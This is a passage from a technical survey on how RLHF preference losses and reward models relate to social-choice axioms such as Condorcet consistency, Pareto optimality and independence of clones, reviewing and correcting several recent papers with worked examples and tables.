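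Changing how responses are sampled would not solve the problem in general. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every fixed sampling distribution there are preferences under which IPO fails to put the Condorcet winner first. In its counterexample, as in the running example, the Condorcet winner beats both rivals narrowly and one rival beats the other by a wide margin. For any given preferences with a Condorcet winner, some sampling distribution does put that winner first. In the running example, a overtakes b once c makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses. But choosing such a distribution requires some knowledge of the majority preferences that training is supposed to discover.

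The same paper proves that IPO is monotonic in the sense that if the share of annotators who prefer a to b rises and nothing else changes, the odds of a against b do not fall. When rankings are complete and the policy can set each response's probability freely, IPO's implicit reward also satisfies PO, by the same argument as for Borda. With log-linear policies, however, IPO violates both PO and PMC. This, too, is an inference from the linear theorem, which applies because the squared loss is strictly convex and is smaller at its target than at a gap of zero.

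Claims about which axioms newer losses satisfy also depend on assumptions. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) lists the Bradley–Terry, exponential and hinge losses as satisfying PO, which can be true only for separate rewards, since all three violate it with linear ones. It also lists a new loss, soft Copeland, as satisfying majority and Condorcet consistency. But the paper's theorem about the minimum of this loss shows only that each pair, taken alone, gets a reward gap in the majority's direction. That doesn't determine the order of three or more responses, whose gaps have to be consistent with one another. The loss also includes a penalty on squared reward gaps, and if that penalty is strong, the optimal rewards again follow the Borda count. In the running example, b then comes first and both axioms fail.

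## Losses that follow the majority instead of individual votes

Bradley–Terry puts b ahead of a in the running example because the five votes for b over c outweigh the narrow vote for a over b. The simplest repair is to replace the votes on each pair with one label, the majority's choice, and fit the reward to those labels, so that the two margins no longer differ. With separate rewards, this restores all three majority axioms. With linear rewards, it restores pairwise majority consistency (PMC), but training can still reverse a unanimous preference.

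### One label for each pair

Ge and colleagues write the majority loss as

Σ 1[n(a ≻ b) > n/2] · ℓ(r(b) − r(a)),

where n is the number of annotators and the indicator 1[…] equals 1 if more than half of them prefer a to b, and 0 otherwise. In the running example, the sum has three terms of equal weight: a over b, a over c and b over c.

They prove that minimizing this loss satisfies PMC, even with linear rewards, if ℓ never decreases and takes some value below ℓ(0). ℓ doesn't have to be convex. Suppose some permitted θ produces the majority ranking. Multiplying θ by a large number widens every reward gap in the direction of its label, which brings the total loss as close as desired to its lower bound, zero for the logistic loss. Any other ranking reverses at least one label, and the loss on that label alone is at least ℓ(0), or 0.69 for the logistic loss. In the running example, rewards of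 10, 5 and 0 for a, b and c reduce the total to 0.013.

No finite rewards reach the bound, so Ge and colleagues define the output as a ranking whose parameter vectors can bring the loss arbitrarily close to it. The majority loss also corrects the failure in the earlier example with six responses, where Bradley–Terry gave c a higher reward than c′ even though all five annotators preferred c′. The larger group's ranking is feasible in that example, so the majority loss returns it, with c′ above c.

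### What a majority label leaves out

A majority label is the same whether the vote was three to two or five to zero. In classical voting, this does not prevent Pareto optimality (PO). If every annotator prefers y to z, then y beats z and every candidate that z beats, so Copeland's rule ranks y higher without using the margins. But a linear reward may not be able to produce the Copeland ranking. It must then contradict some majority, and the labels don't show which majorities are unanimous.

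Ge and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, every C1 rule violates Pareto optimality. Their proof uses nine responses with four features. Responses g₁ to g₄ each have 1 in a different feature and 0 elsewhere, and h₁ to h₄ have −1 in place of the 1. The ninth response, z, has 1/5 in every feature. Each of five annotators ranks one of the g responses first, z second, the other three g responses next, and the h responses last.

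If no g response has more than two first places, z beats every other response by majority. But no linear reward can put z first, for the same reason as in the earlier example with seven responses, so the rule must rank another response above z.

Suppose the rule ranks g₁ above z. Ge and colleagues give a profile with the same majorities in which one annotator ranks g₂ first, two rank g₃ first and two rank g₄ first. All five rank z second, so they all prefer z to g₁. Since a C1 rule uses only the majorities, it must still rank g₁ above z. There is a matching profile for each of the other g responses, and in every profile all five annotators prefer z to every h response. Whatever the rule returns, it therefore violates PO on one of these profiles. The construction wouldn't work with only three features, because if nobody ranked g₁ first, two responses would share all five first places and one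 of them would beat z.

Minimizing the logistic majority loss on these nine responses gives g₁ and g₂ rewards of about 2.8 and z a reward of about 1.9. The loss therefore violates PO on the profile in which nobody ranks g₁ first.

The profile in the proof has no majority ranking, because its majorities contain a cycle from g₁ through g₂, g₃ and g₄ back to g₁. Ge and colleagues mistakenly remark that it has one, which no linear reward can produce. The remark is easy to correct, because the same features and argument work if the majorities instead rank z first, then g₁ to g₄ in order, then h₄ to h₁.

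A C1 rule has to treat a profile whose majorities form a feasible ranking exactly like one in which every annotator submits that ranking. If it satisfied PO, it would have to return that ranking in both cases, so it would also satisfy PMC. The theorem rules out such a rule. Satisfying both axioms therefore requires something more, such as explicit constraints for the unanimous pairs, as in the leximax Copeland rule that Ge and colleagues propose, or small departures from linearity, as in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*.

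### Copeland's rule from separate rewards

Xiao and colleagues study the logistic version of the same loss with a separate reward for each response, and call the method Copeland RLHF. They assume complete rankings and no tied majorities, which an odd number of annotators guarantees. The argument that led from votes to the Borda count also applies to labels, so the rewards rank the responses by the number of labels each wins. A response wins one label for each rival it beats by majority, so its total is its Copeland score. In the running example, the output is a ≻ b ≻ c.

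The method satisfies the following axioms because Copeland's rule does. A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so it has the highest possible score, and each rival scores lower because it has lost at least once. This gives Condorcet consistency, which implies majority consistency. If the majority preferences form a ranking of m responses, the scores run from m − 1 down to 0 in the same order, which gives PMC. For PO, the published proof shows only that the unanimously preferred response never has the lower score. But that response also beats the other directly, so its score is strictly higher, as the axiom requires.

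Xiao and colleagues present this as a more direct route than that of Ge and colleagues, who found that the majority loss violates PO. The two results don't conflict, because Xiao and colleagues use separate rewards, which can produce any ranking, unlike the linear rewards Ge and colleagues study. The positive result therefore concerns the likelihood and doesn't show that a reward model with shared parameters would respect unanimous preferences.

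The proof also has a gap, because it starts from the first-order condition, which assumes that some finite rewards are optimal. A Condorcet winner wins all its labels, so no finite optimum exists in the cases that Condorcet consistency covers. As with the Borda result, a small penalty on squared rewards fixes this. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared rewards, the rewards in the running example are 1.76 for a, 0 for b and −1.76 for c.

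When a majority label replaces the individual votes, the minority's votes no longer restrain the model. Fitted on its own, a 60 to 40 vote gives a reward gap of 0.41. With the label, the data support an unlimited gap, and only the penalty stops it at 1.76. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of a against b by about 44 million, although two of the five annotators prefer b. Xiao and colleagues raise a related worry about policies that produce only the majority's choice, and propose criteria under which response probabilities match vote shares.

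Maximizing the likelihood here produces Copeland's rule, even though that rule is not a maximum likelihood estimator under any model of independent votes, because the votes are first converted to labels and the likelihood is that of the labels. Because of this conversion, merging two groups of annotators can change a result on which both groups agree. Ge and colleagues give an example in which two groups have identical Copeland rankings of seven responses, with a first and b second, but b scores higher than a when the groups are combined. This reversal cannot happen under the Borda count.

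### One annotator per pair

Most developers collect only one judgment of each pair of responses. Xiao and colleagues argue that this practice already makes RLHF satisfy the majority axioms, and they offer this as an explanation for why RLHF works well despite the negative theorems. They assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of distinct responses. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and one annotator's choices may form a cycle.

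Under this assumption, every vote share is 0 or 1. Each vote is also the majority label for its pair, so the ordinary reward-model loss is the same as the majority loss. Standard RLHF with separate rewards then satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency. It doesn't satisfy PO in the sense Xiao and colleagues use for incomplete data. For example, if one annotator chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, all three rewards are equal, even though the only vote on a and b favors a. Majority consistency has no clear meaning here, because annotators with cyclic choices may have no favorite.

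Dong and colleagues cite the result together with its important condition. The axioms hold for the profile of recorded labels. They may not hold for the people who could have supplied those labels, and in the running example they do not.

Suppose a randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, independently of the other pairs. The label favors a over b with probability 0.6, a over c with probability 0.6, and b over c always. Response a then wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and b wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4. In the remaining 24% of cases the labels form a cycle, and all three responses get the same reward. The fit always agrees with the labels when they form a ranking, but it puts a, the population's Condorcet winner, first only 36% of the time, compared with 40% for b.

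The expected numbers of labels won are 1.2 for a, 1.4 for b and 0.4 for c, which equal their Borda counts. This holds in general because a vote share is the probability that a random label favors a response. The Copeland score computed from single labels is therefore a noisy estimate of the Borda count, so collecting one label per pair adds noise to Borda's rule and doesn't turn it into a majority rule.

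More labels per pair help. The table assumes a large population with the same proportions as the five annotators. It also assumes that each pair gets new, randomly chosen annotators and that developers replace their votes with a majority label.

| Annotators per pair | a first | b first | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 25 | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| 101 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

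If the same 25 people judge all three pairs, cycles disappear and option a comes first 85% of the time. Developers now buy one judgment per pair, but reliably detecting a 60 to 40 majority takes dozens, whether or not the same people judge every pair.

The assumption also permits a single contractor to rank all the responses to a prompt, as usually happened when OpenAI collected the InstructGPT data. The labels then form that contractor's ranking, and a fit with separate rewards reproduces it. If the contractor is chosen at random, a comes first with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. PMC holds for every prompt, but only because one person provides all the labels for that prompt.

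So far each prompt has had its own rewards, but a real reward model shares parameters across prompts, which undermines the explanation further. Suppose 500 prompts ask essentially the same question, each with its own versions of a, b and c and one label per pair. If the model gives matching responses the same reward, the loss adds up 500 labels for each pair, of which about 300 favor a over b. This is the loss for 500 annotators and one prompt, and its minimum is close to the original fit, which puts b first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* likewise describes training on labels from many annotators and contexts as Borda-like. The theorem about single labels applies to a model that treats every prompt separately, and such a model learns nothing it can use on a new prompt.

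Xiao and colleagues don't discuss the difference between recorded labels and the population, but they limit their claim, which partly answers the objection. They call the consistency of RLHF in practice "largely incidental", a by-product of annotation costs, and warn that it may disappear if developers start collecting several labels per pair. They recommend majority labels in that case. They say the main limitation of their proposal is that it needs far more annotators and data, since with current datasets it is identical to standard RLHF.

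Similar trade-offs appear in work on how to spend an annotation budget. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that a method based on Borda and Copeland scores produced better rankings than comparing random pairs when annotation was practically unlimited. For tight budgets, it recommends Swiss InfoGain, which is designed to get as much information as possible from each comparison.

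### Following majorities without computing them

A loss can also favor majorities while training on individual votes if its penalty for a wrong order levels off, whereas the logistic loss's penalty keeps growing. If every wrong order gets about the same penalty, training mostly counts disagreements, as the Kemeny rule does, and *a* comes first in the running example.

An and colleagues construct two such losses. Write Δ for the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Their soft Kemeny loss is

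σ(−Δ/τ),

where the temperature τ > 0 controls the smoothing. The loss is near 0 if the order is clearly right, 1/2 if the rewards are equal and near 1 if the order is clearly wrong. As τ approaches zero, the average loss approaches the share of votes that the ranking contradicts. An and colleagues prove that, if the optimal parameters converge to a limit without ties, this limit produces a ranking with the fewest disagreements among all feasible rankings.

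The temperature τ matters less than the theorem suggests. Dividing τ by ten has the same effect as multiplying every reward by ten, so lowering τ leaves the optimal ranking unchanged if training can scale the rewards freely, as it can with separate or linear rewards. The optimal linear parameters may then shrink toward zero, where every pair is tied and the theorem doesn't apply. The limit is informative only when something else, such as a fixed length for θ, sets the scale of the rewards.

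With separate rewards, soft Kemeny follows Kemeny's rule at any temperature. σ(−Δ/τ) is the probability that independent Gumbel errors, added to the rewards after division by τ, reverse the pair's order. The total loss is therefore the average number of disagreements over the random rankings these errors produce. This average can't be lower than the fewest disagreements any single ranking has, and training approaches that minimum by spreading the rewards apart in Kemeny's order.

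The second loss, soft Copeland, is

−tanh[κ(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)] + (λ/2)Δ².

Here κ, which An and colleagues write as β, controls how quickly the first term levels off, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on reward gaps. Without that penalty, the loss for a single pair with a clear majority would keep falling as the gap grew.

Despite its name, this loss also leads to Kemeny's rule. As κ grows and λ shrinks, the loss on each comparison approaches −1 if the ranking agrees with it and +1 if it disagrees. The average loss is then twice the share of disagreements minus one, so the ranking that minimizes disagreements also minimizes the loss. The paper's limit theorem about Copeland scores holds the rewards fixed and counts how many responses each response outranks in the model's own ranking, so the annotators' votes don't enter the count.

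Copeland's and Kemeny's rules agree when the majorities form a ranking, but they can differ when the majorities form a cycle. In the earlier election with 23 voters, each candidate has one win, so Copeland's rule ties all three, and majority labels give them equal rewards. Kemeny's rule chooses B ≻ C ≻ A, which overrules only the narrowest majority. Soft Copeland with separate rewards approaches this ranking.

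Both losses satisfy anonymity and also neutrality, which means they treat all responses alike. An and colleagues also claim a form of monotonicity for soft Copeland: a vote for a response always pushes its reward gap upward as long as the gap is smaller than κ/(4τλ). That bound is too large. With κ = τ = 1 and λ = 0.01 it is 25, but beyond a gap of about 3.2 the penalty is stronger than the vote and pushes the gap back down. The proof compares the penalty with the largest push a vote can exert, but that push weakens as the gap widens. Soft Kemeny has no penalty, so a vote for a response always pushes its reward gap upward. Both statements concern the slope of the loss for a single comparison and do not establish the monotonicity axiom for the fitted ranking.

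The paper's summary of axioms contains two more errors. It lists soft Kemeny as satisfying Condorcet consistency but not majority consistency, which is impossible because a response that more than half of the annotators rank first is always a Condorcet winner. It also lists linear Kemeny and every majority-based rule as Pareto optimal, but Ge and colleagues proved that linear Kemeny and all C1 rules fail Pareto optimality when rewards are linear. Losses that level off aren't convex, so the earlier theorem about convex losses doesn't cover them, but that doesn't make them Pareto optimal.

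An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic votes over 5, 7 and 9 alternatives, with one free reward per alternative. They generated the votes from ordinary utilities, nearly tied utilities, sharply separated utilities and cyclic preferences. They measured how often each loss picked the Copeland winner and how many pairs it ranked differently from Kemeny's method. In the paper's plots, soft Copeland recovered the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable but became erratic near ties, and soft Kemeny stayed much closer to Kemeny's ranking than Bradley–Terry did. In a second experiment, where each vote came from one of several hidden contexts with different utilities, Bradley–Terry often failed to choose the Condorcet winner, while soft Kemeny always chose it.

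An and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry stayed far from Kemeny's ranking even when the votes came from ordinary utilities, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. If vote shares rise with the utility gap and every pair is compared equally often, a better alternative has a higher Borda count, so the exact Bradley–Terry fit should match Kemeny's ranking. The reported distance would then have to come from sampling noise, unequal comparisons or incomplete training, not from the aggregation rule. The result for hidden contexts doesn't conflict with the theory, because mixing several utilities can produce vote shares like those in the running example.

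Losses of this kind have a practical advantage over majority labels in preference training, because they don't need several judgments of the same pair. With 500 similar prompts and one label per pair, no single pair has enough labels to compute a majority, but a shared reward fitted with soft Kemeny would still rank *a* first, because about 60% of the pooled labels favor *a* over each of the others.

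Soft Kemeny is harder to optimize than the logistic loss. Its slope, σ(Δ/τ)σ(−Δ/τ)/τ, is small whenever the gap is large, whether the order is right or wrong. An and colleagues describe this as a benefit for pairs that the model already orders correctly. But if a pair is wrong by a gap of 5, the logistic loss has a slope of 0.99, near its maximum of 1, while soft Kemeny has a slope of 0.007 at τ = 1 and 0.00009 at τ = 0.5, so a model that starts with a confident mistake may hardly correct it. Finding the Kemeny ranking is also NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. A smooth loss with the same optimum doesn't remove that difficulty, so gradient descent may settle on a ranking that isn't Kemeny's and lacks its guarantees. The experiments, with at most nine free rewards, are too small to show how often this would happen in a language model.

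## Restoring Pareto optimality with linear rewards

Majority labels don't show which preferences are unanimous, so no loss computed from them alone can guarantee Pareto optimality with linear rewards. Ge and colleagues solve this by imposing the unanimous preferences as constraints. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* lets each response's reward depart slightly from linearity. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* keeps the ordinary loss but changes which pairs annotators compare.

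### Leximax Copeland subject to PO

Leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO) builds a ranking from the top down. The result must be a ranking that some linear reward produces and that respects every unanimous preference. First place goes to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that come first in at least one such ranking. LCPO then fills each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier choices fixed.

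Each trial is a linear program that searches for a θ with r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for every pair in which a is already required to rank above b. The margin of 1 rules out ties but doesn't exclude any strict ranking that some θ can produce, because scaling up θ widens every gap in reward.

The earlier example with nine responses shows what the PO constraint does. In the profile where nobody ranks g₁ first, all five annotators prefer z to g₁. The Copeland scores are 8 for z, 6 for g₁ and g₂, 5 for g₃ and g₄, and at most 2 for the h responses. Suppose ties go to the lower-numbered response.

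LCPO tries z first, but no linear reward can put z on top. It then rejects g₁, because everyone prefers z, and accepts g₂. After that, z takes second place, followed by g₁, g₃ and g₄. The order of the h responses is now forced, since their rewards are the negatives of the others. The result is

g₂ ≻ z ≻ g₁ ≻ g₃ ≻ g₄ ≻ h₄ ≻ h₃ ≻ h₁ ≻ h₂,

which θ = (0.15, 1, 0.1, 0.05) produces. Without the PO constraint, g₁ would have taken first place. The output still overrules the four annotators who prefer z to g₂.

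Ge and colleagues prove that LCPO satisfies PO, pairwise majority consistency (PMC), majority consistency and winner monotonicity. PO holds by construction. PMC holds because, if the majorities form a feasible ranking, that ranking is the Copeland ranking and respects PO, so LCPO's first choice for each position succeeds. Majority consistency holds because a response that more than half of the annotators rank first has the highest Copeland score, and those annotators' ballots are feasible rankings with it on top.

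To check monotonicity, suppose a comes first and an annotator moves it up. No other response gains Copeland points, so the rule tries no new response before a. The only new unanimous preferences favor a, so every response that failed the test for first place still fails it, and a still passes.

These guarantees require a linear reward that respects all the unanimous preferences. Such a reward exists if every annotator's own ranking is feasible. If none exists, LCPO can't fill even the first place in its ranking. LCPO also requires the majority's choice on every pair and a list of the unanimous pairs. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both by sampling, or fitting a parameter vector to each annotator's comparisons and deriving a complete ranking from it. Sampling is a weak test of unanimity, since a preference held by 95% of a population looks unanimous in 77% of samples of five people.

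LCPO also determines only the order of the rewards. The program accepts any θ that meets its constraints, so a three-to-two majority can get as large a reward gap as a unanimous vote. If the policy step, with β = 0.1, used such a θ without rescaling it, even the smallest permitted gap, 1, would multiply the odds of the higher-ranked response over the lower-ranked one by about 22,000. Developers would have to choose the scale of the rewards another way.

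### Why Kemeny's rule loses Pareto optimality

Ge and colleagues also adapt Kemeny's rule, choosing the feasible ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the annotators' rankings. This linear Kemeny rule still satisfies PMC. It also satisfies a form of separability that LCPO violates. If the rule produces the same ranking for two groups of annotators, it produces that ranking for the combined group too, because disagreements add up across groups.

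Their counterexample to PO has a simple structure despite its 20 responses. There are seven features and six annotators. The responses form seven groups, and everyone agrees on the order of the groups. The order within each group depends on one inequality between two entries of θ:

θ₁ > θ₂, θ₂ > θ₃, θ₃ > θ₄, θ₄ > θ₅, θ₅ > θ₆, θ₆ > θ₇, θ₇ > θ₁.

These inequalities form a cycle, so at least one must fail. All six annotators accept θ₁ > θ₂, and exactly five accept each of the others. The group governed by θ₁ > θ₂ has only two responses, while the other groups have three each. Reversing the unanimous pair therefore adds six disagreements. Reversing any other group reverses three pairs on which the annotators split five to one, which adds twelve.

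Linear Kemeny therefore reverses the unanimous pair. That pair contains the response that all six annotators rank first, so majority consistency fails as well.

Requiring the rule to respect unanimous preferences restores Pareto optimality but violates separability. Suppose three more annotators join the first six, and one of them rejects θ₁ > θ₂. The three alone produce a ranking that the first six can also produce under the constraint, if ties are broken in its favor. When the two groups are combined, θ₁ > θ₂ is no longer unanimous, so the constraint no longer applies to it, and the rule reverses that preference even though eight of the nine annotators hold it.

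### A small correction to each reward

*Axiom Satisfiability* avoids the assumption that a suitable linear reward exists. It gives each response c its own correction, or slack, ε_c:

r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c.

With enough slack, any ranking is possible. The method therefore looks for the smallest total that satisfies the axioms. The linear program LP2 minimizes

Σ |ε_c|

subject to

⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η for every pair (a, b) in P.

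Here η is a small positive margin, and P contains the pairs whose order the rewards must respect, with the preferred response written first. Each entry of θ must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise a θ with very large entries could meet every margin with hardly any slack.

If the majorities form no cycle, P contains all of them. An earlier version, LP1, dropped every majority that was not unanimous if there was a cycle anywhere, so it could fail to put a Condorcet winner first. LP2 instead orders the responses by number of majority defeats, fewest first, and drops only the majorities that contradict this order.

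No unanimous preference is lost in this way, because the preferred response always has fewer defeats than the other, by the same argument that shows Copeland's rule satisfies PO. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it keeps all its victories. The corrected rewards satisfy PO, PMC, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency, whatever the features are.

The total slack in LP2 is at most η⌊m²/4⌋ for m responses, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This follows from setting θ to zero and spacing the corrections η apart in an order that respects P. The bound can't be improved by more than a factor of two, because the total is at least half the bound when everyone submits the same ranking and the features are nearly identical. The total is thus meaningful only relative to η, and a small total doesn't by itself show that the preferences are nearly linear.

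Positive slack doesn't show that linear rewards are inadequate, either, because η may just be too large. Let κ be the largest margin that a permitted θ can give all pairs in P at once. If κ is positive, the optimal total slack is zero exactly when η ≤ κ.

A test that doesn't depend on η shows exactly when a linear reward can order every pair in P correctly. It can unless some nonnegative weights, not all zero, make the weighted feature differences x_a − x_b add up to zero. A correct θ would give every difference a positive reward, so the reward of their weighted sum would be positive, but the reward of zero is zero. In the earlier case of three responses on a line, with features 0, 1 and 2 for a, b and c, the ranking b ≻ c ≻ a fails the test because the differences for b ≻ c and b ≻ a, 1 − 2 and 1 − 0, add up to zero.

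### What remains when the corrections are gone

The corrections exist only for responses in the dataset. To score a new response, developers have to use θ alone, which the theorem about corrected rewards doesn't cover.

*Axiom Satisfiability* gives an example with one feature, whose values are −3, −2, −1 and 60 for responses c₁ to c₄. A single annotator ranks c₃ ≻ c₂ ≻ c₄ ≻ c₁. With η = 1, LP2 returns θ = −0.0161 and a total slack of 3.03. Without the corrections, this θ misorders four of the six pairs, while any positive θ misorders only two.

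LP3 is meant to reduce such errors. It adds the penalty

λ Σ max(0, η − ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩),

summed over P, to LP2's objective. The penalty replaces a count of misordered pairs, which would make the problem an integer program and hard to solve. Raising λ can increase the total slack, but never beyond (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋, where d is the number of features and Δ is the largest distance between the features of two responses in a pair in P.

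The sum is a hinge loss on majority labels, and it measures the size of errors instead of their number. In the example, the paper reports that LP3 with λ = 30 returns θ = 0.0158 and halves the number of errors, but the program as stated does neither. The errors add up to 5.10 at θ = −0.0161 and to 6.89 at θ = 0.0158, because c₄ is so far from the others that misplacing it produces a very large error. Both parts of the objective are smallest at θ = −0.0161, so LP3 returns the same θ as LP2 for every λ.

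P depends only on which response wins each majority vote, because every unanimous preference is also a majority preference and none is dropped. With consistent tie-breaking, the θ from LP2 or LP3 is therefore the output of a C1 rule, and no C1 rule can guarantee PO with linear rewards. So on some profile of the nine responses, θ alone fails to respect a unanimous preference, even though LCPO finds a linear reward that respects them all.

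One could instead impose the margin on θ alone for unanimous pairs and allow corrections only for the other pairs. The linear reward would then satisfy Pareto optimality whenever any linear reward can, but the paper does not test this version.

### The experiment on the Habermas Machine data

The 500-question experiment whose results on unanimous pairs appeared earlier uses rankings collected for the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write statements meant to help people find common ground. The researchers sampled the questions from 2,710 small elections, which gave them 2,000 statements. They set η to 0.00001 and measured how often θ alone reversed a pair in P. In further runs, they compressed the 768-dimensional embedding to fewer features.

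| Features | Method | All pairs in P reversed | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majorities reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | LP2 | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| 768 | LP3 | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| 768 | Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| 500 | LP3 | 13.31% | 5.07% | 16.12% |
| 500 | Linear Bradley–Terry | 20.50% | 3.34% | 26.35% |
| 150 | LP3 | 23.48% | 9.26% | 28.17% |
| 150 | Linear Bradley–Terry | 25.71% | 8.34% | 31.40% |

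With all 768 features, LP3 reversed 1.39% of the pairs, while linear Bradley–Terry reversed 17.51%. LP3's total slack was about 0.0025. With θ set to zero, corrections alone would need at most 0.02, so the linear part removed most of the need for corrections. LP3 took 12 minutes to run, and linear Bradley–Terry took 50.

But LP2 and LP3 were fitted to the pairs in P, and the paper describes no test on other pairs, so the 1.39% is a training error. It shows that a linear reward can agree with nearly all of these majorities, but not that it would agree with majorities on new statements, and handling new statements is the reason for deploying θ alone. Much of the agreement may come from the large number of parameters, since LP3's error is almost ten times as high with 500 features as with 768.

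The comparison favors the linear programs in other ways. They were fitted to the majorities used for scoring, whereas Bradley–Terry was fitted to individual votes and would contradict some narrow majorities even with a perfect fit. The Bradley–Terry optimizer stopped after at most 100 steps, and its parameters had to lie between −1 and 1. That limit hardly restricts a linear program that needs reward gaps of only 0.00001, but it may have kept the Bradley–Terry rewards too small to fit the votes well.

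Unanimous pairs are the fairest comparison, because both methods should get them right. On these pairs, LP3's advantage disappears with fewer features. In all four compressed runs with 500 elections, Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than LP3, probably because LP3 treats a five-to-zero vote like a three-to-two vote. When the features can't satisfy every majority, Bradley–Terry penalizes reversing a unanimous pair more than reversing a narrowly decided one.

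### Comparisons spread evenly in every direction

*Enforcing Axioms* keeps the loss and the linear reward and studies whether better-chosen comparisons can restore PO. If an annotator ranks responses by a linear reward with vector v, her choice between a and b depends only on the direction of x_a − x_b. PO can then apply to every direction x, including those that no comparison in the dataset covers. It requires that ⟨θ, x⟩ > 0 whenever ⟨vᵢ, x⟩ > 0 for every annotator i.

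When the annotators agree on at least one direction, this requires θ to be a sum of their vectors with nonnegative weights. The Bradley–Terry fit in the earlier example with six responses, about (0.22, 0.09), fails this test because writing it as a combination of (1, 4), the vector of three annotators, and (−1, 0), the vector of the other two, requires a negative weight on (−1, 0). That negative weight is why training reversed the unanimous pair.

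*Enforcing Axioms* proves that minimizing the loss satisfies PO in every direction if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, every difference x_a − x_b has length 1, and at least two annotators' vectors point in different directions. The loss must also be convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions.

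Because the data distribution is rotationally symmetric, an annotator's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to her vector, and rotating θ toward her vector reduces the loss. Suppose θ violates Pareto optimality, so every annotator prefers some direction x but ⟨θ, x⟩ is negative. Adding a multiple of x to θ brings it closer to every annotator's vector. If this shortens θ, stretching it slightly restores its original length. The rotated θ has a lower loss for every annotator, so the original θ was not optimal.

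For Bradley–Terry, there is a more direct argument that also gives the answer. If a comparison's preferred response leads by a reward gap s, its loss is

−log σ(s) = −s/2 + log(2 cosh(s/2)).

The last term is the same for s and −s, so with uniform directions its total depends only on the length of θ. The first term is linear. For a fixed length of θ, its total is lowest when θ points along the sum of the annotators' vectors, each scaled to length 1. Every annotator's vector has a positive weight in that sum, so Pareto optimality holds.

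For the five annotators above, θ would point along (−1.27, 2.91). This θ ranks c′ above c, as all five do, but it also ranks b above a. The three annotators with the vector (1, 4) prefer a, so PMC still fails.

*Enforcing Axioms* proves that PMC fails under uniform data for every strictly convex loss that meets the other conditions, and questions whether PMC is desirable here. With two groups of annotators, PMC requires θ to follow the larger group's vector exactly. If one group's share grew from 49% to 51%, θ would have to jump from the other group's vector to its own, whereas the fitted θ moves gradually between them.

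The result requires comparisons of equal length. *Enforcing Axioms* constructs a counterexample with uniform directions in which vertical comparisons are slightly longer than horizontal ones. Two groups of nearly equal size have nearly opposite vectors, so they agree on only a narrow range of directions. When annotators disagree, large reward gaps on long comparisons raise the loss, so θ tilts toward the horizontal and reverses some of the preferences the groups share. If vertical comparisons were twice as long as horizontal ones and the larger group's vector pointed at 45 degrees, θ would point at about 38 degrees in the limit as the groups approach equal size and opposite vectors.

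Developers can equalize the lengths by scaling each difference vector to length 1 before computing the loss. This doesn't change any linear annotator's choices. The lengths may also vary at random, as long as their distribution is the same in every direction and for every annotator.

Uniform directions are much harder to obtain. *Enforcing Axioms* suggests looking for imbalances, then reweighting the comparisons or collecting more, but it gives no bound on how many comparisons are enough. A finite sample determines θ only approximately, so training could still reverse a unanimous preference that some annotators hold by a narrow margin.

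### Choosing a repair

| | LCPO | LP2 and LP3 | Uniform comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Some linear reward respects all unanimous preferences | None about the features or the annotators' reward functions | Annotators have linear rewards, and the data are uniform with equal lengths |
| Information needed | Majorities and unanimous pairs | Majorities | Individual votes on suitably spread pairs |
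| Computation for m responses | Up to m(m + 1)/2 linear programs | One linear program | Ordinary training |
| PO on the training responses | Yes | Only with the corrections | Yes |
| PMC on the training responses | Yes, if feasible | Only with the corrections | No |
| New responses | θ can score them, with no guarantee | θ can score them, with no guarantee | θ can score them, and PO holds |

For 2,000 responses, LCPO could require about two million linear programs. It suits a small, fixed set of responses for which developers have several complete rankings. LP2 is more useful as a measurement because, when η is small enough, its slack shows how far a set of features is from representing the majority preferences. Developers could use LP2 to compare embeddings before training a reward model, if they put the features on a common scale.

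Only uniform comparisons protect unanimous preferences about new responses, which are most of what a deployed reward model scores. Uniform comparisons are most plausible when the voters are written principles, because a language model can judge additional pairs cheaply. Even then, real responses may differ along relatively few directions in the embedding, and developers can't write a pair of responses for every direction that the theorem covers.

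## Near-duplicate responses and independence of clones

Responses sampled from a model often include several versions of the same answer. A Bradley–Terry model with a separate reward for each response ranks them in the same order as the Borda count, so adding a single extra version can change which response comes first.

### From a school election to paraphrases

Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, introduced the axiom with a story from when he was 12. He was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, so he also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If Charlotte's supporters would otherwise have voted for Michelle, the extra nomination won him the election.

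In Tideman's definition, a group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them or tied with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether someone from the group wins, or whether a given outsider wins. Plurality voting fails because clones split their supporters' votes. The Borda count fails in the opposite way, because a candidate gains when every voter ranks a clone immediately below it.

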